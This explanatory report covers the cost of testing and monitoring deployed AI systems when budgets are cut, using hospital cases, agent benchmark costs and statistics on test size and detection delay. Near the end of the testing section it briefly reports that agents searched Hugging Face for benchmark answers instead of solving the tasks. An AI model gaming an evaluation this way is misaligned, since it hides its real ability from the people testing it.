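# Sustaining Safety Testing and Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems Under Budget Pressure

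## What keeps a deployed AI system safe, and what it costs each year

A deployed AI system is an AI model in real use, together with the software, data and people around it. A system that passed its tests before release can become unsafe afterwards, because the data it receives change, suppliers update the software it runs on, and staff start using it in unplanned ways. Safety work is the continued work of testing the system, measuring how it behaves, repairing it and dealing with the companies it depends on. An organisation pays for this work every year the system runs. Budget pressure is a cut, freeze, shortfall or expiry of funds that leaves less money than the existing work needs.

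Control Tower, a risk-prediction tool at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, gives an idea of the work involved. It estimates every inpatient's need for palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness, at two hospitals. The clinic put it into service in 2018, and it runs about 80,000 times a day using 126 items of patient data. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes its upkeep and includes part of the error log.

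Almost none of the problems in the team's log concerned the model itself, as the year from late July 2021 shows. On 30 July the team fixed a fault in how the model read troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for the test that was not in the model's training data, so troponin tests seemed to be slowly disappearing. In September other software competed with Control Tower for computing capacity, and the team had to scale back its score updates. In January 2022 an overnight database refresh ran late and spoiled the morning's scores. In May a change of server certificate caused more errors. Suppliers also caused trouble. Model errors had followed an April 2021 upgrade of the hospital's record software, made by Epic. The team pieced the log together from old emails, so it is almost certainly incomplete.

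Four team members took month-long turns checking a dashboard on Mondays and Thursdays. They had no confirmed outcomes to check the predictions against, so the dashboard compared the past two weeks of scores and inputs with the training data. If the team found a fault, it could send clinicians one of four coloured notices, from blue (all normal) to red (do not use the tool until a fix is in place). When nothing was wrong, a check took five to ten minutes, which adds up to only 9 to 17 hours a year. The money goes on building the dashboard, which took six months, and on staff who can work out that a fall in troponin tests comes from a coding change and not from the patients.

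### Terms, and who does the work

Testing means running a system on chosen cases, before or after release, to see whether it fails. Monitoring means measuring how it behaves in real use, as the Monday and Thursday checks do. Drift is a loss of accuracy or safety over time as inputs, users or components change; the troponin code is a small example. A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to see whether anything got worse. Canvas Medical does this with its AI agent, which turns recorded consultations into chart entries. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) ran seven versions of the agent on the same 823 cases.

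Coverage is the share of systems, uses or interactions that testing or monitoring reaches. Recall is the share of real failures that a check catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Detection delay is the time between a failure's first occurrence and its discovery. In a seeded test, staff place a known failure in the monitoring stream to see whether anyone catches it. A leading indicator measures whether safeguards are working, such as whether a scheduled check took place, while a lagging indicator measures harm that has already happened. Off-boarding is the planned withdrawal of a system, which includes dealing with its data and contracts and returning to other ways of working.

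Mayo is both the developer of Control Tower and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. When the developer and deployer are separate organisations, it is easy for neither to take responsibility for the work. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts, most of them in the United States, and found maintenance tasks that no profession claimed. One computer scientist did not think checking deployed models was a researcher's job. They suggested the hospital's IT team, then ruled it out because old software already overwhelms it. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor to catch errors with taking every player except the goalie off a soccer field.

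Some people affect an AI system's safety without knowing it. Mayo's radiology department runs 17 algorithms of its own. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them stopped running because the description attached to a type of scan had changed. Nobody had reason to think an algorithm depended on that description. The team noticed when a weekly email showed a run count of zero.

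### NIST's account of monitoring

The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up the subject in March 2026 in a document numbered AI 800-4. Its authors, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, define monitoring as "any type of measurement", possibly continuous, such as tracking, evaluation or data collection, once a system is in at least partial working operation. That is wide enough to include a regression test. For budgeting the narrower sense is handier, since a regression test costs money when something changes and live measurement costs money all the time. They sort monitoring into six categories:

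- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operational: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is it transparent to people, and of high quality?
- Security: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it adhere to the relevant regulations and directives?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

Control Tower's dashboard covers functionality and part of operations. Covering the whole list would take a hospital much more than ten minutes on a Thursday.

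The study drew on three online workshops, held in April and May 2025, and a review of 87 papers. Reported attendance was over 250, but the figures for each workshop (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes, and two reviewers sorted them by theme. The study lists what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how common or expensive each difficulty is.

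Several attendees named the cost of comprehensive monitoring as a barrier, especially where a human has to be in the loop or an AI agent works through a long task. They suggested that some organisations avoid monitoring because of its price. Attendees also raised staffing repeatedly. Qualified experts are hard to hire, and one attendee warned that an organisation without them ends up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Attendees said that developers have no reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, and that few organisations have any incentive to report incidents. One complained of waiting months for approval to run even a study exempt from the usual ethics rules, which suggests that some of the barrier is paperwork that a bigger budget wouldn't remove.

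### One-off costs, yearly costs and costs that grow with use

Some testing costs are one-time. For the chart-writing agent, clinicians spent 919 hours, including training, writing down what a good note should contain for each test case. Shah and colleagues compare this with roughly $3,600 in computing for each version tested. Their figures imply a rate of about $100 an hour, which makes the clinicians' time worth about $92,000, or as much as the computing for about 25 rounds of testing. This remains a one-time cost only as long as the test cases resemble what happens in the clinic.

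Other costs recur. Ahmed and colleagues (2025), cited in the review *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, estimate that AI eye screening costs $10,000 per site to acquire, $3,000 to connect to existing systems and $10,000 for ongoing support. For AI tools that track antibiotic resistance, the larger and more recurrent costs usually come after deployment, in retraining, revalidation, quality control and staff training, according to *From surveillance to intelligence*.

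When budgets are tight, the most important thing about a recurring cost is whether it grows with use. Computing costs do, because suppliers often charge by the session or by the token (a fragment of text that a language model processes as a unit). Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, which drafts notes from recorded consultations, costs $0.25 a session for a hospital that pays by use (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026, *Paying for clinical AI*). The cost of human review also grows with use, because each case takes a reviewer's time.

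The costs of expertise, tools and contracts barely change with the volume of use. Natarajan and colleagues cite a health system that gave an AI note-taker to more than 2,400 clinicians at no apparent added cost per user, and kept a ten-person team for set-up, training and troubleshooting. Software has not replaced such teams. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources and found that tools largely automate the detection of problems, while people still do much of the configuring, investigating and responding. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluate it in live production, so a manager hoping to buy software in place of staff has little evidence to go on.

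Fixed costs are hardest for small sites to cover. Idoko, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, modelled the cost of AI that detects blocked brain arteries on stroke patients' scans and put the break-even point at about 3,992 patients a year. A hospital with half as many patients needs much the same expertise and contracts but must cover their cost from half the activity.

### What a 20% cut removes

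Suppose a hospital spends $400,000 a year on one AI tool (all figures here are invented). It spends $180,000 on the supplier's licence and hosting, under a multi-year contract, and $100,000 on technical support for users. The remaining $120,000 goes to safety work: $70,000 for a part-time analyst and monitoring software, and $50,000 for clinicians to review 5,000 of the tool's outputs at $10 each. Now the hospital has to save 20%, or $80,000.

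| How the hospital finds $80,000 | Left for safety work | Left for reviews | Outputs reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut (for comparison) | $120,000 | $50,000 | 5,000 |
| Every line falls by 20% | $96,000 | $26,000 | 2,600 |
| Licence fixed; support and safety work lose $40,000 each | $80,000 | $10,000 | 1,000 |
| Licence and support both fixed | $40,000 | nothing | none |

If the rest of the budget is fixed, the share of safety work lost equals the size of the cut divided by safety work's share of the budget. Here that is 20% divided by 30%, or two thirds. The remaining $40,000 does not cover both the analyst and the software, so the hospital also has to give up one of them. If safety work made up a fifth of the budget or less, a 20% cut could eliminate it.

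Few managers would choose the bottom row on purpose, so the less severe rows deserve more attention. An evenly spread cut still removes 48% of the reviews, because the analyst and the software are paid for first. That figure assumes that the supplier agrees to lower its price mid-contract. Sharing the cut with user support removes 80%. A hospital could protect the reviews and let the analyst go, but then nobody would be left to investigate why reviewers keep seeing the same error.

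A budget freeze can have the same effect without anyone deciding on a cut. If the supplier bills the $180,000 by session and use rises by a fifth, the bill rises by $36,000. If that money comes out of safety work, 1,400 reviews remain to cover more sessions.

### Why safety work is easy to cut

Safety work prevents harm, but financial accounts don't record the harm it prevents. UW Health, an American health system that uses AI to draft consultation notes, got a rare look at the value of this work. After a template change, the accuracy of diagnosis coding in its notes fell from 79% to 35%. Staff monitoring the system caught the drop, redesigned the template and retrained users. Wang and Wang (2026) discuss the case in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* and argue that the cost of monitoring should be compared with the cost of the same decline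 going unnoticed. They are right, but a finance department sees only the cost of monitoring.

When this work is not done, people also tend to notice late. One expert interviewed by Owens and colleagues had worked at an institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. The problem was discovered because a researcher happened to think the data made no sense.

Some failures are noticed immediately. When Mayo's program for outlining the arteries of the head and neck crashed, specialists had to do the outlining from scratch, and Cook and colleagues report that the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. The specialists filed tickets. Staff will defend a budget that prevents this sort of failure because it affects them the same day. Funding for catching wrong answers that arrive on time and look normal is most at risk.

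The deployer pays for monitoring, while much of the benefit goes to patients, who do not see the budget. A developer can sell one model to hundreds of hospitals and watch it closely in only a few. A legal expert told Owens and colleagues that a model would break at a small community clinic in Idaho "and we're not gonna notice". Owens and colleagues argue that institutions can have a reason not to look, because they do not always face liability for harms they never knew about. The interviews are good evidence of neglect, since nearly all the participants knew that models degrade and few could point to a system for dealing with it. That institutions prefer ignorance is the researchers' interpretation, drawn from a small sample that they found partly through personal contacts. For many hospitals, it would be enough to say that nobody requires the work. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for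 clinicians, describes checks and recalibration after release as "rarely funded and even more rarely mandated".

Few organisations could say what they were cutting, because few people measure running costs. Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 117 economic evaluations of medical AI. Only 57% reported operating costs and 28% included the cost of implementation, yet most concluded that the AI saved money or was worth its price. These costs are missing partly because 63% of the studies looked at tools in early development, which had no running costs to measure. Even the 57% probably overstates how many studies counted full running costs, since an evaluation can report a hosting fee as an operating cost and leave out the cost of paying people to check the outputs.

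Wang and Wang report that a trial of AI-written nursing handover notes at three Taiwanese hospitals estimated savings of 474 to 981 nursing hours a month, against $1,871 to $2,464 a month to run the AI. The study did not directly measure what it took to monitor the system.

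## Testing on a smaller budget

The cost of testing is easier to find than the cost of monitoring because researchers who test AI agents have begun to publish what they spend. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Researchers usually test agents on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Here, a run is one attempt at one task, and a pass is one run of every task in the set.

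An organisation that tests an AI system pays for test cases, repeat runs, computing, grading and expert time. Careful testers repeat each case because the same agent can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time, and every repeat uses computing. A person or a second AI model grades the results. Experts design the test, read the logs and try to provoke failures that nobody thought to write a case for. The organisation gets an estimate of how often the system fails and a list of particular failures to fix. A cheap test can estimate the failure rate well but do badly at finding particular failures.

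### What tests cost

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found in the leaderboard's records that a single coding task cost from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and on the scaffold, the software that manages the model's tools and retries. One pass through GAIA, a set of 165 questions for general assistants, cost a median of $140 and a maximum of $2,829, before any discount for text the supplier had already processed.

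That money bought only one pass for each combination of model and scaffold. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, estimates by multiplication that eight passes would have cost about $320,000, an amount nobody has actually spent.

Costs from autumn 2026 are in the same range. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass through SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix 500 real software faults, at several hundred dollars. A pass through the related SWE-bench Multimodal costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive of the three models the paper compares. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a median cost of $225 across 13 agents for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 45 cents per task.

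Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the most advanced models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because those models are bigger and produce more reasoning text. So a hospital that stays with a model of fixed ability should see its computing bill for tests shrink, but one that always moves to the newest model, as suppliers often force customers to do, should not. Thorough testing of the most advanced models costs far more. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, guessed at millions of dollars a year.

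Grading can cost as much as the work it grades. PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and grades the results against 8,316 criteria. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, one full run costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for an AI grader. A stronger grader would have cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 for all 20. Many groups could not afford even the cheaper set-up, so OpenAI made a version that never runs the agent's code. This halves the cost of the agent's work and cuts grading to $10 a paper, but code that looks correct can now pass even if it crashes when run.

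These bills rarely include labour. Kapoor's team reports that setting up one benchmark could take a person a week before shared software cut that to hours. After paying for the runs, the team searched the logs with an AI tool and found a data leak that had invalidated one customer-service agent's results. The logs also showed agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, which scores alone would not have revealed.

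A tester can also save money by stopping each run early, and most agent tests do this by capping the number of tokens an agent may use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of token budgets in *More compute, more capability* (2026). Models solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. One recent model could handle tasks that take a skilled person about 40 minutes when it had 2.5 million tokens, and about 4 hours when it had 50 million. A cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so a tester may record that a model cannot do a task when it only ran out of tokens.

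Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. This probably doesn't contradict AISI's results, because they changed a setting for how much the model reasons, whereas AISI changed how many tokens an agent could use in total before the tester stopped it. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. A hospital testing a tool that answers patients' questions can therefore probably keep a tight cap on tokens, but anyone testing whether a model could break into a network should not.

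### What a cut does to the statistics

If a system fails at a true rate of p and its runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n runs do succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, since at any higher rate the result would be less likely than that. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

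At $1.84 a run, 3,000 runs cost about $5,500 and, if none fails, give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. A tenth of the money, about $550, buys 300 runs and, if none fails, a bound of 1%. If people use the system a million times a day, those bounds allow up to 1,000 and 10,000 failures a day. The real number may be much lower, but these tests can't show that. If one run fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs.

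Small tests also tend to miss rare failures. If 0.1% of runs fail, a test of 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of showing at least one failure, while 300 runs have a 26% chance. An organisation that cuts its testing from 3,000 runs to 300 will most likely see no failures, and its managers may take that as good news.

Comparing two versions takes more runs than people expect. *AgentAssay* (2026), on regression testing for agents, gives the standard formula for the runs each version needs:

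n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The two failure rates are p₁ and p₂. The z values come from the normal distribution and set how often the test may raise a false alarm or miss a real change. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for a false alarm at most 5% of the time and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). Detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 4% requires 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 runs of each version, which cost about $4,200 in total. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives a rule of thumb, sixteen times the variance divided by the square of the gap between the rates, which yields 1,160 runs of each version.

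Two fairly harmless changes can reduce that number. AgentAssay's own calculation tests only for deterioration, not for change in either direction, which takes about 900 runs. This loses little for a team that only wants to know whether an update made things worse. Running both versions on the same cases can reduce the number further. At best, about 390 cases would be enough, if the new version fails every case that the old one failed, plus some others. An agent whose results vary from run to run won't reach that minimum.

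The table shows what smaller numbers buy. The last column assumes separate cases for each version, and the costs are for one version.

| Runs | Cost at $1.84 a run | Upper bound if none fails | Failures a day the bound allows, at a million uses | Chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $5,520 | 0.1% | 1,000 | over 99% |
| 1,140 | $2,100 | 0.26% | 2,600 | 80% |
| 570 | $1,050 | 0.53% | 5,300 | 51% |
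| 300 | $550 | 1% | 10,000 | 30% |

At half the recommended number of runs, the comparison detects a doubling of failures only about 50% of the time. Detecting a rise in a rare failure from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 runs of each version, or $43,000 a version, which is more than Kapoor and colleagues spent on their whole leaderboard. That is too expensive to repeat after every update, so finding rare failures has to depend on choosing the test cases well.

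Teams often compare the scores of whole passes instead, but these scores also vary from pass to pass. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine passes per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of passes needed. The number also depends on the benchmark. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), which compares methods for improving agents automatically, finds that distinguishing two methods whose scores differ by 3.4 points takes 5 independent runs of each method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A team therefore has to measure how much its own scores vary before it can budget for repeats. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that without repeats, a measured difference mixes the effect of the update with ordinary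 variation between runs. Setting the model's temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero does not remove that variation.

All these figures assume independent runs on cases that resemble real use. Testers usually break the independence assumption by running a few cases many times. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, one agent succeeded in 60% of single runs but in all eight of eight runs only 25% of the time. If every run had independently had a 60% chance of success, all eight would have succeeded less than 2% of the time. The agent must have consistently solved some tasks and failed others.

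Survey statisticians correct for the correlation between runs of the same case, ρ, by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per case. With 300 cases, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs provide about as much information as 545 independent ones. The bound is then 0.55% instead of 0.1%, and a comparison between versions needs 5.5 times as many runs. New cases provide more information than repeats, but they are expensive, so a team short of money may repeat old ones. Each of Canvas Medical's test cases took about $110 of clinicians' time, against about $4 of computing for each version tested.

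Unrepresentative test cases are a bigger problem, and more runs of the same test do not fix it. Suppose a test leaves out a kind of use that makes up 1% of real use, and the system fails half of those cases. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the bound from 3,000 clean runs, and even 3 million runs would not change it. Ndzomga calls benchmark tasks a convenience sample and cites a review that found flaws in the tasks or grading of seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks. On the airline part of τ-bench, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original tasks.

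### Cheaper tests and what they miss

Using fewer test items saves the most, and it works well for static benchmarks, in which a model answers each question once. Researchers cut the computing for HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. Another team replaced the 14,000 questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with 100 and estimated the full score to within about 2%. For agents, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that computing falls by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Agent benchmarks already have few tasks, and each one is a long run that can unfold in many ways.

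The agent figure comes from Ndzomga, who used past results to keep only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had passed. Tasks that all agents pass or all agents fail don't help distinguish good agents from bad ones. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, and the rankings stayed mostly accurate. Even in the hardest check, in which the new agents used unfamiliar scaffolds, the best methods of choosing tasks put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Estimates of the agents' actual scores were much less reliable. The method also first needs results from five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and Ndzomga advises against using it for claims about absolute ability.

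A hospital deciding whether its one system is still safe needs tests that can find rare failures. The filter preserves the ranking of models but almost inevitably weakens the ability to find such failures, because it discards tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails. If a dangerous error shows up on a task that 97% of agents get right, the filter removes that task. It also removes the tasks that nearly every agent fails, which may be where the worst problems are.

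Asgari and colleagues measured part of this loss. They compared fourteen ways of choosing 10%, 20% or 50% of the tasks in each of ten agent benchmarks without running the agent first. They then used published results for 12 to 101 agents per benchmark to see what each smaller test would have found. They also tried an adapted form of Ndzomga's filter, which found fewer failures than random choice on eight of the ten benchmarks when it selected a fifth of the tasks.

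The methods that estimated scores well differed from the ones that found failures. Sorting tasks into categories by type and length, then taking one from each category in turn, cut the cost of testing one agent on SWE-bench Verified from $225 to $47, and the estimated score was off by 0.8 percentage points. For the typical agent, this method found 29 failures, compared with 27 for random choice. The best method for finding failures used another language model to rate how hard each task looked and ran the hardest first. It found 53 of the typical agent's 136 failures (39%), but its estimate of that agent's success rate was off by about 26 points.

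Asgari and colleagues describe this as nearly twice as many failures within the same budget, but they measure the budget in tasks, and hard tasks cost more to run. The difficulty-first test typically cost $80 and the random one $45, or $1.51 and $1.64 per failure found. Rating the tasks cost another $8, which wipes out the advantage for a single test. On the multilingual version of the benchmark, difficulty-first testing cost $2.35 per failure and random choice $1.95. Choosing hard tasks saves little money, but it is worth doing when the number of runs is limited, for example when a supplier caps how many requests a tester may send.

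None of the failures in that study was rare either. The typical agent failed 27% to 77% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. It is still unclear how well any of these methods would find a failure that happens once in a thousand uses.

#### Testing in stages

A team can run a cheap test first and pay for a more expensive one only for what passes, or only when something looks wrong. Flash-HELM, which builds on the work that shrank HELM, gives every model a rough test and only the top candidates a detailed one. Ndzomga similarly recommends using the small set for routine checks and the full benchmark for big jumps in ability and occasional drift checks. *EarlyEval* applies the idea within a single run by predicting the outcome before the agent finishes.

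The weakness of staged testing is that its small first stage can miss rare failures. A version that fails 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of passing 100 runs without a failure, and then nobody runs the second stage. Stopping a run early has a similar drawback, since an agent might do everything properly until the last step and then charge the wrong credit card. Staged testing is safest for choosing between candidates, where a wrong choice slightly lowers quality. As a safety check, it needs a rule that the full test also runs on a fixed date, regardless of the small test's result.

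#### AI graders

At the $10 per review that the hypothetical hospital paid, grading 3,000 runs by hand costs $30,000, more than five times the cost of the computing. An AI grader can cost less, but the 3/n bound covers only the failures the grader detects. If it catches half of them, 3,000 runs with no detected failures put the upper bound on the true failure rate at 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

People therefore have to check the grader. If they re-read a random 300 of the 3,000 outputs that it passed and find nothing wrong, they have shown only that fewer than 1% of its passes are mistakes. They would have learned almost as much from 300 human gradings alone. A seeded test of the grader, using 30 outputs that people already know to be failures, works much better. If the grader catches all 30, its miss rate is probably below 10%, again by the 3/n rule, and the full test's upper bound on the failure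 rate rises only from 0.1% to about 0.11%. The seeded test is unreliable if the real failures don't look like the planted ones, and a team that has just lost its experts will have difficulty judging whether they do.

#### Ranking uses by risk

Random testing allocates runs by how often people ask each kind of question, not by how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose 1% of the questions to a hospital assistant are about drug doses, where a mistake could kill. A random sample of 3,000 runs contains about 30 dose questions, so even if the assistant answers them all correctly, its failure rate on doses could still be as high as 10%. If the budget falls to 300 runs, a random sample contains about three. Spending 200 of the 300 on doses would, if there are no failures, give an upper bound of 1.5% for doses and 3% for everything else. The smaller test then protects the patients at most risk better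 than the larger one did, but it gives a much less precise estimate for ordinary questions.

This is probably the best use of a reduced budget, though direct evidence is lacking. The closest study, by Asgari and colleagues, ranked tasks by difficulty rather than harm. It does show that failures can be concentrated in certain kinds of task. In one group of coding tasks, a Claude model failed 9 of the 59 shortest and 7 of the 14 longest.

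Ranking tests by risk only works if somebody knows where the risk is. Mayo's new troponin code and changed scan description would not have been near the top of any sensible ranking. Part of a small budget should therefore go on a random sample of everything, perhaps a fifth, though the exact share is a judgement call.

#### Sharing results

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* says that laboratories, academics, auditors and journalists each pay for nearly the same tests, then publish a single accuracy number that nobody else can build on. It promotes a common format for publishing full results, Every Eval Ever, and argues that reusing each expensive test just once would save more than every compression technique combined, but gives no calculation to support this. Still, of the ways to save money discussed here, only sharing results can tighten the bound on rare failures. If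 ten hospitals each run 300 different cases on the same system without a failure, together they have 3,000 failure-free runs and a bound of 0.1%, and each hospital pays $550.

Hospitals that pool their test results need to be using the same system, which is hard to ensure. An agent's results depend on its scaffold and token limit as well as its model. Kapoor and colleagues also found that suppliers replaced the model behind an unchanged name without notice, and that resellers served versions of a model at different numerical precision under one name. If the hospitals all ran the same 300 cases, they would learn little more than one hospital would by running them alone. They would do better to share their results and keep their cases private, because published cases leak. In Kapoor's logs, agents searched Hugging Face for the benchmark instead of solving the task.

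### What goes first

When testing budgets shrink, repeat tests probably go first, then tests of rare cases, then expert probing, then retesting after small updates. This order is largely an inference from what each item costs and how much anyone would miss it, because nobody seems to have followed a test budget through a series of cuts.

The best evidence is on repeated runs. Kapoor and colleagues ran each configuration only once, even with $40,000 to spend, and single runs are normal in published results. This is because running a test once instead of eight times saves seven eighths of the computing and doesn't change the score on average. It does make the score less reliable, but few score tables show that. The leaderboard's team later paused its tests of new models to work on reliability.

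Rare cases cost more to test than common ones, because experts have to think of them and agents take longer over hard tasks. Removing them also tends to raise the score, so a shrinking test can make a system appear to improve. This suggests that organisations under budget pressure drop rare cases before common ones, but that is an inference. The closest thing to a measurement is the effect of AISI's token caps, which cut off the longest tasks first.

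The evidence on expert probing is mostly testimony. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes a testing company that was asked for a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw sells for $50,000 to $100,000, and the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Some testers also told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* (2026) reports that METR, which tests advanced models, has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the funds it has raised. A hospital that lets its only AI tester go to save money may therefore be unable to find another when its budget recovers.

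Retesting after small updates probably comes under pressure because the test costs the same however small the change. If the old version's results are already on file, each new version needs 1,140 runs. These cost about $2,100 in computing alone, or about $25,000 a year for monthly updates. A manager will ask why a change to a few lines of instructions needs such an expensive test. It is not known how often organisations skip retesting, but a small change can do serious damage, as the new template at UW Health did.

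## Monitoring with fewer reviewers and less computing

Monitoring is a daily expense, and following one failure through it shows where the money goes. Suppose a chain of hospitals runs an assistant that answers 200,000 questions a day, and one evening it tells a patient to take ten times the right dose of a painkiller. (The assistant and its numbers are invented.)

### From the log to the repair

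The assistant's software logs each exchange. Storing the text is cheap, since 200,000 exchanges a day at 10 kilobytes each take up 2 gigabytes. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write that a log useful to investigators also records the actions an AI agent took, changes to its permissions and who approved each modification. They warn that storing what users write raises privacy concerns, so part of the cost is probably legal work and access control.

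An organisation can save money by logging only the final answers, or only some of the exchanges. Naveed and colleagues explain that if the assistant looks up documents before it replies, a log without those documents can't show whether the search found the wrong page or the model misread the right one. An agent can also reach a correct answer by an unsafe route, which a log of final answers wouldn't show. If the software logs only one exchange in ten, no later check can cover more than 10% of them.

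Next, a classifier, which is a program that sorts exchanges into harmless and suspicious, checks the dose answer. According to Sidhu's team, large providers run fast classifiers while the system is answering, send whatever these flag to slower classifiers that need more computing, and periodically search the stored logs for problems that the fast ones can't detect. All this takes computing, and if the provider saves some by switching to a weaker classifier, the wrong dose may pass as a normal answer.

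If the classifier flags the exchange, a person reads it and decides whether it is a real failure. This takes a skilled reviewer a few minutes, and most flags are harmless. If the failure is real, the reviewer has to reach someone with the authority to warn clinicians or switch the assistant off, so the hospitals need someone on call. Slow escalation can also break the law, because the EU AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. Engineers then have to find the cause and fix it, and the assistant may go on giving wrong doses until they do.

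The harm is roughly the number of failures a day multiplied by the number of days until the problem is fixed, so a week's wait in a reviewer's queue does as much damage as a week before anyone notices the problem.

Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. A help desk is therefore part of monitoring, even though budgets list it as user support. A hospital that cuts its help desk to protect its monitoring software may still become less able to detect failures.

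### How long a failure goes unnoticed

Let N be the number of interactions a day, p the share that fail, s the share that somebody or something reviews, and r the recall of that review. The system fails N × p times a day, and the review catches each failure with probability s × r. It therefore catches N × p × s × r failures a day on average, and the expected wait for the first one is

1 ÷ (N × p × s × r) days.

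Suppose the assistant gives 200,000 answers a day and fails dangerously once in every 100,000, or twice a day, and reviewers catch 80% of the failures they see. If they review a random 5% of the answers, they will catch the first failure after 12.5 days on average, by which time about 25 failures will have happened. If they review 1%, it will take 62.5 days on average, and about 125 failures will have happened.

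| Share reviewed | Reviews a day | Expected wait | Failures by discovery | Chance that nobody has noticed after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 12.5 days | 25 | 9% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 62.5 days | 125 | 62% |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 125 days | 250 | 79% |

On average, 1 ÷ (s × r) failures occur by the time the problem is found, regardless of N and p. A hospital with a tenth of the traffic takes ten times as long on average to find the problem, but the average number of patients who get a wrong answer by then is still 25. The wait also varies a lot. One time in twenty, it is more than three times the average, which is over six months if the hospitals review 1% of answers.

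Common failures show up much sooner than rare ones. If 1% of answers were wrong, reviewing 5% of traffic would reveal the problem in about 18 minutes and reviewing 1% in about 90, assuming that reviews continue around the clock. A drop in accuracy as large as the one at UW Health would show up in a few dozen reviews. Reviewing less therefore hardly affects the detection of large, sudden failures, but it delays the discovery of rare ones by weeks or months.

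The formula assumes that the reviewed answers are a random sample, that the failure rate is constant and that one case is enough to raise the alarm. If people need to see three cases before they recognise a pattern, the expected wait triples. Complaints shorten the wait. If one in a hundred affected patients complains and somebody reads the complaint, this detects as many additional failures as reviewing another 1.25% of all answers.

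### When the reviewers can't keep up

A person might review 100 answers a day, so reviewing 5% of the assistant's traffic by hand would take 100 people. Usually, a classifier screens all the traffic instead, and people review only what it flags. If the classifier has a recall of 0.8 and reviewers recognise every real failure it flags, the expected wait to catch a failure falls to 15 hours.

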